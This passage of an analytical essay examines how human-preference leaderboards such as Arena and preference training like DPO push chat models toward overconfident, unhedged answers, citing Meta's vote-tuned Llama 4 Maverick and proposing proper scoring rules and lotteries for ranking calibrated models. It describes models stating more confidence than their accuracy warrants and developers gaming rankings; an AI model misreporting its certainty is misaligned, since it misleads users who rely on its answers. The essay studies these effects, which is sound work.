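Three days after the release, Arena wrote in a statement that Willison reproduces that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles and added the released version to the site. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quoted a social media post that put it 32nd. Meta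 had labelled the customised model experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast a few weeks later that it had been "relatively easy" for the company to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. So at least one large developer has tuned a model for Arena's voters.

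The published battles also show what the tuning changed. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the released Maverick the same prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair showed a trait more. They measured the trait's "strength" as the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed it more, minus the share in which the released version did. They applied the same measure to 10,000 Arena battles from the summer of 2024, comparing the answers voters chose with the ones they rejected.

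| Trait | Arena votes, 2024 | Experimental Maverick against the released one |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.16 | +0.97 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More avoidant in tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Voters only slightly preferred wordier answers, but the version tuned for them was wordier almost every time. It also used more bold and italic text (+0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (+0.95). This is what critics mean when they say that tuning turns a voting bias into a trait. But the two versions hardly differed in admitting uncertainty, the trait these critics are concerned with, even though the 2024 votes had favoured answers with more confident statements (+0.10).

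The strength of −0.03 is small, but the change could be larger on prompts that called for doubt. If only 5% of pairs gave either version a reason to express doubt, the released version could have expressed more doubt in 4% of pairs and the experimental version in 1%. The trait also combines uncertainty with disclaimers of ability, and it is unclear whether the missing doubts were warranted. Still, in the clearest known case of tuning for votes, Meta got a model to second place mainly by making its answers longer, livelier and more heavily formatted.

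Arena's later policy requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. This protects people who choose a model by its rank. It also means a developer who tunes for votes must now release the tuned version, whereas in 2025 most people who downloaded Maverick got the plainer one.

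Developers can also tune a model without training it. Under the policy Arena had in April 2026, the developer of a public model could choose its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. One line asking for direct answers might change how sure the model sounds. The later version of the policy omits the provision on system prompts.

### Training on the votes

Arena gives developers material for training. It shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models", and an earlier version of its rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes. Developers need votes to learn which style wins. A company that runs its model on its own servers also receives every prompt Arena sends to it, but the prompts show only what people ask.

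Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out Llama, Gemma and others, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The researchers' figures for downloadable and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

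To test how useful Arena data are for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying how much of the training material came from Arena battles. An automated judge then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
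| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, equivalent to about 200 points under the rating formula. Arena fairly objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a machine judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show a gain of that size on Arena. Practice on the right topics could also explain the gain, since 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the copies trained on Arena data hedged less, so the experiment shows that training on such data can raise the win rate, but not how it affects humility.

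### How training enlarges a small preference

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train a chat model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. It adjusts the model to make the following quantity small:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The probability of an answer is $\pi_0$ under the original model and $\pi$ under the trained model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

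Now let every pair consist of one answer with and without a hedge, and let a share $w$ of voters prefer the flat version. The average loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flat})}{\pi(\text{hedged})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{flat})}{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' data preferred plain text to hedged text in roughly 54.5% of pairs, which is odds of about 1.2 to 1. Raised to the tenth power, those odds multiply the model's odds of giving a plain answer by about 6. A model that would have hedged 20% of the time on a given prompt would hedge about 4% of the time. If 65% of voters preferred the plain version, as in the toy model, the odds would grow almost 500-fold and the hedge would practically disappear.

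This effect is much stronger than that of selection among 27 variants, which removed 3 points. Real training won't match this calculation exactly, because it usually stops before it reaches the minimum and the answers in real pairs differ in many other ways. Training also weakens strong habits less than weak ones. If the original model hedged 99% of the time on a certain kind of question, the 54.5% preference would lower that only to 94%.

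*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that a model trained to reproduce example answers learns to match how often each answer occurs in the examples. If 45.5% of them contained a hedge, the model would hedge about 45.5% of the time. Preference training, by contrast, depends only on which answer wins, so it keeps raising the probability of the winner.

Developers can weaken a bias before it reaches the chat model, as they have with the bias towards long answers, which people had complained about for years. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, penalised them. Some of these overcorrected, choosing a concise wrong solution to a school mathematics problem over a wordy correct one. But the developers had not corrected the bias against hedging,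 and all five reward models still preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

### What happens to uncertainty during training

Several studies from 2026 measured models' confidence before and after preference training, mostly from the models' internal probabilities rather than their wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from every stage of training. They counted an answer as highly confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

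| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitation training | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but much of the increase comes from the model being confident far more often. The error rate in the last column, calculated from the other two, is a fairer measure, and it roughly tripled. The 95% threshold is an average per token, so a three-token answer that just meets it has an overall probability of only 86%. This makes an error rate of 13% less alarming than it looks. The increase in the rate is harder to dismiss, because the answers stayed about three tokens long throughout.

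Preference training accounts for only part of the rise. Confident answers had already become less reliable after imitation training, and they became slightly less reliable again when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. So a company could ignore human votes and still produce an overconfident model. The number of confident errors also depends on the set-up. Huang and colleagues report 97, 63 and 186 for the same Mistral base model in different tests.

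Xie and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training one small model, Qwen3-4B, in different ways on the same data. Imitation training cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. The two studies therefore found opposite effects for imitation training. Xie and colleagues' version may have helped because it included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were right.

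In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) measured something closer to expressed doubt. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school math problems and then check its own solutions, answering "pass" or "fail". They trained one copy with DPO to prefer correct solutions and another to prefer correct checks.

| Training | Problems solved | Own errors it flagged | Right answers it flagged | Share of flags that were right |
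|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 51% |
| To prefer correct solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% | 40% |
| To prefer correct checks | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 68% |

Both trained copies overlooked more of their own mistakes. Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that preference training makes a model less likely to express uncertainty even when it should. Both copies doubted themselves less often, so a count of hedges would rate both as less humble. But the last column, again calculated from the others, shows that they differed in how often their doubts were right. That share fell for the copy trained on solutions and rose from 51% to 68% for the copy trained on checks, so a user could rely more on the second copy's doubts than before training.

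The test used 350 problems for two of the models and 250 for the third, so the original model made only about 59 errors. Some of the drop among the copies trained on solutions may be because their remaining errors were harder to spot. The pairs came from an answer key, not human preferences.

The most direct comparison of wording comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more hedges. They attribute the difference to the feedback stage, which fits the raters' dislike of hedges. But the feedback came from paid raters and other sources, and the comparison doesn't show whether the lost hedges had been warranted.

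### Do models near the top express less doubt?

If votes had steadily reduced expressed uncertainty, newer chat models should express less of it than older ones. Findeis and colleagues compared recent models with GPT-4o, from 2024, on 500 prompts from Arena. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the responses, but its ratings might be biased towards its own model family, so the researchers repeated them with Claude Haiku 4.5. Positive numbers mean that the newer model acknowledged its limitations or uncertainty more than GPT-4o did.

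| Model compared with GPT-4o | Rated by Gemini | Rated by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5 Chat | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | +0.02 | +0.20 |

Models have not generally become less likely to acknowledge uncertainty. Google's models do so less than GPT-4o did, and Google has done well on Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro led in April 2025 and Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026. Critics would predict this pattern, but with only three companies it could easily be a coincidence. The ratings also depend heavily on the rater, and a model that is right more often should express less doubt.

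The same problem affects any comparison between Arena rank and hallucination. By Arena's own count, models that voters like make slightly more accurate claims, but stronger models both win more votes and make fewer errors, which could hide a loss of humility. A useful comparison would test whether, among models with similar accuracy, those with higher Arena scores abstain less or hedge a smaller share of their wrong answers.

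Leading models rarely abstain in any case. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 of them on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models could abstain and were told the penalty for an error, which ranged from 1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only for a model that is more than 99% sure. Yet the models almost never abstained, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. The paper attributes this to training that gives abstention no advantage over a wrong answer, which includes both human feedback and automatic grading. It doesn't compare models by Arena rank.

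The link from Arena to less humble models is an inference, because none of the studies here traces Arena votes through training to a loss of warranted hedges. Meta tuned a model for Arena's voters, reward models score hedged answers lower, and preference training can make a model overconfident, but these findings come from different models and data. A developer could test the link by training two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with Arena's votes and one with votes corrected for hedging, and then comparing how well each copy's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

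### Pressures in the other direction

Arena is one of many influences on developers. Tests that subtract points for errors give them a reason to let models abstain, as GPT-5-mini does far more often than the earlier o4-mini. Arena's own factuality ranking also pushes developers toward accuracy.

Public complaints can also lead developers to drop a style that users had seemed to like. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 because it flattered people too much. But overconfidence is harder to notice than flattery, since a user has to discover the error first. Zuckerberg said that Meta now gives more weight to what people value in its products than to Arena, which he called easy to game. Whether that helps depends on how Meta measures value, because people who rate an answer in an app usually can't check it any better than Arena's voters can.

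Developers who want calibrated models can repair the damage from preference training with fairly little extra work. *The Alignment Paradox* describes a version of DPO that limits how far training can separate the preferred answer from the rejected one when the model is unsure. In long training runs on a Mistral model, this version produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, with no loss on the reasoning tests. Xie and colleagues improved calibration by adding a final round of imitation training on correct answers the model had written itself.

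Companies that build products on these models have a commercial reason to ask for such repairs. Xie and colleagues, who work for Amazon, used a model's confidence to decide when it should look something up. On a set of trivia questions, the model got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the lookups. But their software took the confidence from the probabilities inside the model, so the model didn't have to express uncertainty in its answers. A business customer could get everything it needed this way from a model that never hedged in its answers to the public.

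## Changing who votes, what they see and what they can say

A leaderboard could keep using human comparisons but change the conditions of the vote. In the toy model, a warranted hedge loses mainly because only a share $q$ of voters can tell whether an answer is right, while the rest pick the flat answer with probability $c$. Better-informed voters would raise $q$. New questions or ballots could change how informed voters treat a hedge when both answers are right ($a$) or both are wrong ($h$). A different group of voters might have a different $c$. Several newer arenas have tried such changes, though not to encourage epistemic humility.

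### Source links and expert voters

The easiest way to raise $q$ is to put the evidence next to the answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a section of Arena for models that search the web and cite their sources. They collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

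Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations. An increase of one standard deviation in their number would raise an answer's win rate from 50% to 57%. But irrelevant citations helped almost exactly as much, and citations that contradicted the claim made no clear difference. Most voters probably didn't open the links. An unopened link still signals confidence, so it may raise $c$ without changing $q$.

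Researchers seem to vote differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The table compares the weights from the two arenas, on the same scale as Arena's style weights.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
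|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | −0.154, together with irrelevant ones |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

SciArena's voters rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't, as one would expect from people who read the sources or already know them. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because SciArena also gives both models the same 30 passages and strips out bold text and bullet points. It uses a language model to tidy the formatting, and the rewrite can easily drop a word like "probably", so an arena used to study hedging would have to check for this.

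If expert voters raised $q$ from 30% to 60%, the hedging model in the toy calculation would recover all 10 points it had lost. Neither arena measured reactions to hedges, so this remains a prediction.

Experts are scarce, and each is an expert in only a few subjects. SciArena has about 0.2% as many votes as Arena's text ranking. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals, gathered just over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers. Automated judges can't yet replace experts. The 14 judges tested in *Ideation Arena* matched the experts' view of overall quality between 60% and 73% of the time. The best judge in Zhao and colleagues' test managed 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

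Miroyan and colleagues entered one Gemini model in the general text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the searching version on factual questions. They may have recognised better facts even without links, or they may have liked the precise dates and figures that searching tends to add.

### Asking about accuracy separately

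A single vote forces people to trade accuracy against clarity and tone in their heads. Wu and Aji, whose crowdworkers had rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, proposed collecting separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and computing a rating for each. They call this the Multi-Elo Rating System. It worked well for GPT-4 as a judge:

| Answer | GPT-4's single verdict | GPT-4's verdict on accuracy |
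|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 50 words | 1,096 | 1,158 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1,206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 771 | 1,018 |

When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it no longer rated answers with minor errors above short answers, or answers with major errors above answers with bad grammar. It could evidently detect many of the errors but had been giving them too little weight.

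The crowd's verdicts did not improve in the same way. On accuracy, crowdworkers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, so the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. When they gave a single overall verdict, the gap between the same answers was 33 points. Wu and Aji conclude that the method brought no significant improvement for crowd evaluation. GPT-4 had the advantage of receiving each question in a separate request, while people answered all three on one form. A simpler explanation for the crowd's results is that voters learn nothing new from being asked about accuracy. Asking leaves $q$ unchanged, as did the 20-second wait that Wu and Aji imposed before crowdworkers could submit an overall verdict.

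Asking voters which answer is more accurate does little to reward hedging, even if the voters are informed. If both answers give the same wrong date, they are equally inaccurate, and a voter who follows the instruction should call a tie, so the hedged answer gets no credit for its warning. In the toy model, this sets both $a$ and $h$ to 0.5. With the other values unchanged and an even chance that the answer is right, the hedger's win rate falls from 42.5% to 39.5%. To credit the warning, a leaderboard's operators have to ask voters about it, for example by asking which answer better indicated how far to trust it.

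Voters may find such a question hard. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at once for at least three turns, then compare them on five questions. Only 10% of comparisons ended in a tie on the overall winner, but 65% did on "trust, ethics and safety", so in at least 55% of comparisons people chose a winner without seeing a difference in trust. Ties were much less common on communication style (17% to 20%, depending on age) than on reasoning and task performance (32% to 39%).

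Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test trust. Their category is also very broad, covering reliability and transparency as well as ethics, so a narrower question about certainty might produce fewer ties. The extra questions take up voters' time. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for that time, but Arena doesn't pay its voters.

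### What a tie records

Draws matter for humble models because a voter who sees an abstention next to a confident error may well decide neither response is good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a draw really means two models are equally able. They used three sets of battles: 106,000 from the text arena, 24,000 from the search arena and 30,000 involving images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws.

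They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the updates for draws made the predictions more accurate, including predictions of draws. The relative gain averaged 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each battle, and less for two other systems. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. The gains are small, and Arena might not see them because it fits all its battles at once.

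Draws depended more on the question than on the models. In a sample of 3,000 text battles, a draw was 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered. It makes sense that two correct answers to an easy question would end in a draw, but Tang and colleagues also count "both are bad" votes as draws, and those presumably come from different questions. In an Arena sample reported in *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), "both are bad" votes were nearly as common as ties, at 17.2% of votes compared with 18.8%.

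Suppose one model replies that it doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened, and the other states flatly that it opened in 1859. Let 30% of voters know that the date is wrong and choose "both are bad", since neither answer helped them. Of the rest, let nine in ten choose the flat answer. The abstaining model's result then depends on how the site records the "both are bad" votes:

| Treatment of "both are bad" | Abstaining model's share of the points |
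|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 22% |
| Leave the battle out | 10% |
| A win for the model that abstained | 37% |

Ignoring draws may improve predictions in general, but here it would discard every informed vote and keep the uninformed ones. Counting a draw as half a win for each model is better, though it still treats "I don't know" and a false date as equally bad. Awarding the win to the abstention seems right when the error could mislead someone. Under that rule, if every voter knew the answer, a model would gain by abstaining whenever its chance of being right was below 50%, as on an exam that deducts one point for each error.

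The site shouldn't apply that rule automatically, because "both are bad" may mean that both answers were rude or in the wrong language. It could instead ask which answer would have done more harm if the voter had believed it. This would let an informed voter credit the abstention, or a hedge on a wrong answer, and would add one click to about a sixth of votes. It wouldn't affect the other 70% of voters, and in this example the abstaining model still loses unless at least 44% know the date is wrong.

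Giving voters more options can also reduce ties. FlagEval-Arena, a Chinese site, lets voters call an answer "better" or "much better". It recorded 8.6% ties and 6.3% "both are bad" votes, less than half of Arena's rates. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the voting options, though their users and prompts also differ from Arena's. Someone who slightly prefers a model's abstention can vote for it without committing to a strong preference. However, accounting for strength of preference did not notably change the ranking, so the extra options seem to matter mostly because they reduce ties.

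### Making voters give reasons

A voter who picks the flat answer because it sounded sure might reconsider if they had to write down that reason. In the toy model, this would bring $c$ closer to 0.5. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) required paid annotators to give reasons when comparing how well 15 models played characters in social situations, such as two former colleagues meeting after one of them has become successful. At least three annotators judged each pair on nine points. They had to cite specific content from the responses, and the guidelines ruled out phrases such as "clearer" and "more thorough".

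The longer response won 51.05% of these comparisons, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that their method controls length bias. The evidence is weak because the responses were short and the median difference between winner and loser was only three tokens, so voters had little difference in length to notice. The study also had no comparison group that voted without giving reasons. Wang and colleagues call bias towards confidence "inapplicable by design", since characters in a role-play don't state how sure they are of a fact.

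Giving reasons also doesn't guarantee a better choice. When GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in a deceptive pair, its explanation often described that answer's weakness accurately, and people may likewise give plausible reasons for a choice they based on tone. The method is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators and received 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, the votes in Arena's text ranking would cost about $69 million.

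A smaller sample would be enough to learn why people vote as they do. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract 51,203 judgements from the annotators' comments and sort them into 100 criteria. Arena could ask voters for a reason in one battle in a hundred and count how often they cite an answer's expression of doubt as a point for or against it. Some voters won't know their real reasons, but their stated reasons would still be better than guessing from the winning text, as critics do now.

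### Rankings for different kinds of voter

A separate ranking might better serve people who value caution. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, a user's Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.43 for Elo ratings from the same votes.

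Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, but much of the disagreement between individual rankings and the overall one may be noise. The average user in their sample had asked about 59 questions, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six of that user's battles. A score based on six battles has a standard error of roughly 140 points, so a user with average taste could easily end up with an unusual ranking. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also suggests noise, since a user's taste doesn't depend on the scoring formula. Bradley-Terry scores become extreme when a model has won or lost all of a handful of battles, whereas Elo moves a score by at most 32 points per battle. Ranking the models separately from each half of a user's votes would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

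They also predicted users' rankings from the topics and style of their questions. The error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average ranking for everyone, or 12% lower with Bradley-Terry scores. But they tested this on 18 users and chose the prediction model's design based on its results for those same users, so the gain is probably smaller for new users.

Demographic groups are a sounder basis for rankings than individuals. Petrova and colleagues had at least 1,848 comparisons for each of 22 groups. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

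Arena could ask voters whether they want to be told when a model is uncertain, and publish a separate ranking based on those who say yes. If a tenth of Arena's votes came from this group, each model would have about 4,300 votes on average, enough for a margin of error of around 10 points. What people say they want may not match how they vote, so Arena would have to check that this group votes differently on hedged answers.

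Voters can prefer cautious answers without preferring calibrated ones. Suppose voters in this group who can't tell whether an answer is right pick the hedged version 60% of the time ($c = 0.4$), with everything else in the toy model unchanged. The hedged version then wins 60% of battles when the answer has an even chance of being right, and still wins 52% when the answer is 95% likely to be right. Developers could climb this ranking by putting "probably" in every answer. The ranking would then be biased toward hedging instead of confidence, and readers would learn no more from the hedges than before.

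### Voting once the outcome is known

Programming is the area where voters have come closest to seeing the outcome of an answer before they judge it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) runs the code that the two models write, and users can try the programs before they vote. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of these comparisons, running the code themselves. They agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the original votes and with each other 83.2% of the time. The voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, whereas Arena's voters had done so slightly less often in the 2024 check. The disagreements in *BigCodeArena* came mostly from comparisons where both programs worked but behaved differently in use.

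An arena could extend this to forecasts by asking for the vote after the event, but many voters would never come back. For questions of fact, it could show the results of an automated fact-check instead. Arena already checks claims for its factuality ranking, so it could collect one vote before showing the results and another after. The share of voters who changed their minds when an answer turned out to be wrong would give a rough estimate of how many had missed the error, and so of $q$. But people might vote for whatever the checker approved, even when it was mistaken.

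Even if all of this worked and every voter knew which answers were right ($q = 1$), warranted hedging would sometimes lower a model's rating. A model that hedged on a fifth of its prompts would gain 14 points over an otherwise identical model that never hedged if its answers on those prompts were right half the time. It would lose 11 points if they were right 80% of the time, although its hedges would be warranted in both cases.

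Expertise, working code and known outcomes can help a voter catch one overconfident error, and a question about harm would let the voter mark that error as worse than an abstention. None of these designs measures calibration over many answers, because the site still records only which model won each battle, not how sure each answer sounded or whether it was right. Voters could judge how sure an answer sounds even when they can't check the facts.

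## Comparing models by their stated confidence

Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of being right about when the Suez Canal opened. Both answer 1869, but one says it is 70% sure and the other says it is 100% sure. Someone who looks up the date can score both numbers, which an Arena vote never does. Over many such questions, a good scoring method puts the model that says 70% ahead, even though the two are equally accurate, while the most obvious method puts the overconfident model far ahead.

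### How the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only when reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a widely used example. If a model gives its answer a probability $y$ of being right, and $x$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the model's loss is $(y-x)^2$, where lower is better.

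If the model's real chance of being right is $p$, its expected loss is

$$p(1-y)^2+(1-p)y^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(y-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the difficulty of the question, and no choice of words can reduce it. The other term is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only when $y = p$. At $p = 0.7$ the possibilities look like this:

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | How often it beats an honest 70% |
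|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | – |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

Claiming 50% costs the model as much as claiming 90%, so the rule penalises needless doubt and false confidence alike.

### Why the lower loss should not simply win

A leaderboard built on battles needs a winner for each one, and the natural choice is the model with the lower loss. As the last column of the table shows, the model that claims 100% confidence then wins whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time. This gives it a lead of 147 points on Arena's scale, even though its expected loss is higher, at 0.30 against its opponent's 0.21.

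A claim of 71% would win just as often, because the margin of victory doesn't count. The honest model's developer could respond with 72%, and the claims would keep rising until both models claimed certainty. If the chance of being right were only 30%, the same contest would reward a claim of 0%, so it encourages exaggerated doubt as much as exaggerated confidence.

Forecasting tournaments have had this problem for years. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

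The incentive to overstate confidence is strongest when each question produces its own winner, as each battle does on Arena. If the evaluator instead adds up the losses over several questions before comparing the two models, the one that always claims 100% has the lower total only if more than 85% of the answers turn out right. That happens 15% of the time with ten questions and less than 1% of the time with 50. Pooling doesn't remove the incentive completely, especially for a developer who is behind and has little to lose from a gamble. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no method that picks the winner from the reports and outcomes without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy.

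### Deciding the winner by lottery

Their repair is therefore a lottery whose odds follow the scores. If models A and B have Brier losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ on a question, A wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,(L_B-L_A)$$

When the Suez answer is right, the honest model has a loss of 0.09 and its opponent has a loss of 0, so the honest model wins with probability 45.5%. When the answer is wrong, the honest model's loss is 0.49 and its opponent's is 1, so the honest model wins with probability 75.5%. The answer is right 70% of the time, so the honest model wins 0.7 × 45.5% + 0.3 × 75.5%, or 54.5%, of battles.

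The method works because a model can change only its own loss. Each extra 0.01 of loss lowers its chance of winning by half a percentage point, whatever the opponent reports, so the report with the lowest expected loss is also the most likely to win. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one event under mild technical conditions, no other method that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

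The scoring rule must have a worst possible score, or the odds could fall below zero. That excludes the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite loss for being certain and wrong. Excluding it matters for answers stated without hedging, because the Brier score penalizes slight overconfidence near the top of the scale very little. Claiming 100% instead of 95% for answers that are right 95% of the time adds only 0.0025 to the average loss per question.

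Two proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasts differently. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 51% scores better on average than one of 90% under the Brier score, but worse under the spherical score, which is also proper. An operator who picks a rule is therefore deciding which kind of error matters more.

### Feeding the wins into a rating

Witkowski and colleagues rank forecasters by how many of their lotteries each one wins. They don't discuss Bradley-Terry ratings, but these can be calculated from the same wins. The rating formula needs only the result of each battle, and turning one of a model's losses into a win never lowers its score relative to any other model's. So if the questions are independent, a model that maximises its chance of winning each lottery also maximises its chance of a high rating.

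The formula's assumption about indirect comparisons holds fairly well here too. Suppose A's expected loss is 0.1 lower than B's, and B's is 0.1 lower than C's. Then A beats B 55% of the time, and B beats C just as often. From those results, the rating formula predicts that A beats C 59.9% of the time, while the lottery gives 60%. The agreement is worse when the differences in expected loss are large.

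The lottery's main drawback is that it adds random noise. A 54.5% win rate is worth about 31 points, but the honest model would need roughly 490 lotteries before its lead was two standard errors from zero. An operator could skip the draw and record the odds as fractions of a win, giving the honest model 0.455 when the answer is right and 0.755 when it is wrong. Arena's fit has long accepted half-wins for ties, so it could handle these fractions. The expected rating would be the same, and about 37 battles would be enough to put the lead two standard errors from zero.

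Without the draw, the method is deterministic, so the theorem applies and a developer might again gain by gambling when there are few battles. That gain shrinks as battles accumulate. Fractions look like the better choice for a leaderboard with thousands of battles per model, while the lottery is more useful for a small contest with one prize.

If every model answers the same questions, the operator can publish each model's average loss, or the average margin between two models, without running battles. In the Suez example, the margin is 0.09 per question. Pairing helps when models answer different sets of questions, because the two models in a battle still answer the same one.

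### Paying for right answers as well

Forecasters in a tournament all predict the same events, but chat models choose the answers on which their confidence is scored. Under the Brier score alone, a model asked when a canal opened could give a wrong year, such as 1200, say it is 0% sure, and get a perfect score.

Adding one point for a right answer closes the loophole. The score becomes $x-(y-x)^2$, where higher is better, and a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected score of $p^2$. A model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. The new score runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the old one, so the lottery has to halve each difference in score. This lowers the honest model's win rate in the Suez example from 54.5% to about 52.3%.

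This score is closely related to the announced penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams that now reward guessing. With three points off per error, a model that is 70% sure should abstain and score zero, because guessing would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. But if the higher score wins the battle, the guesser still wins 70% of the time, so announcing a penalty doesn't stop a head-to-head contest from rewarding guessing. If a lottery on the same scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, decides the battle instead, the abstaining model wins 52.5% of the time.

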